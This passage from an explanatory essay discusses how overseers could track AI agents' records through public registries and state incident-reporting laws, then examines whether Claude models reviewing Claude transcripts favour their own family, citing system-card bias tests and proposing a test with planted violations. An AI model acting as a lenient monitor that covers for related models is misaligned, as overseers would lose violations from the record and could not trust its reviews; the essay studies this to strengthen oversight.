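An overseer usually can't see such logs when the agent belongs to another organisation, so it may need a public registry. In the draft standard ERC-8004, clients post feedback under an agent's number. If the operator gives the agent a new model without changing that number, the feedback on the old model will appear to describe the new one.

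Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry can reveal an agent's provider or model. Their MiniRep system needs this information to identify copies. If the registry also issued a new code for each version, clients would know that feedback on earlier versions may no longer apply.

State laws are beginning to create official records of serious failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

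California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the form to ask for the model's exact version. A regulator with three reports from one developer would know whom to hold responsible, but might not know whether the same version caused all three. Adding a version identifier would solve this with little extra work. The law mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so developers may never report many of the failures that belong in a useful track record.

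### Models that review their own family

When Anthropic has Claude review millions of transcripts from Claude models, any leniency towards those models could leave violations out of the record. Anthropic has tested for one form of this leniency by checking whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it, and reported the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

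*Section 4b*, which summarises part of the card, reports a difference of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Anthropic has apparently kept testing for related biases, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the later system card, lists a section on "self-serving bias".

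The small average effect of labels for the two stronger models is reassuring, but an average can hide large shifts on individual transcripts, as Popov's experiment showed for documents. The test also can't detect leniency caused by a familiar style or a shared mistake instead of the label.

Anthropic's search of its logs is a small check on this, because Claude found all four known incidents again. But a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could learn more by planting known violations in transcripts from Claude and in similar transcripts from other developers' models, then comparing how many Claude catches in each group. With 200 violations in each group and a catch rate near 90%, Anthropic could detect a difference of about 6 percentage points.
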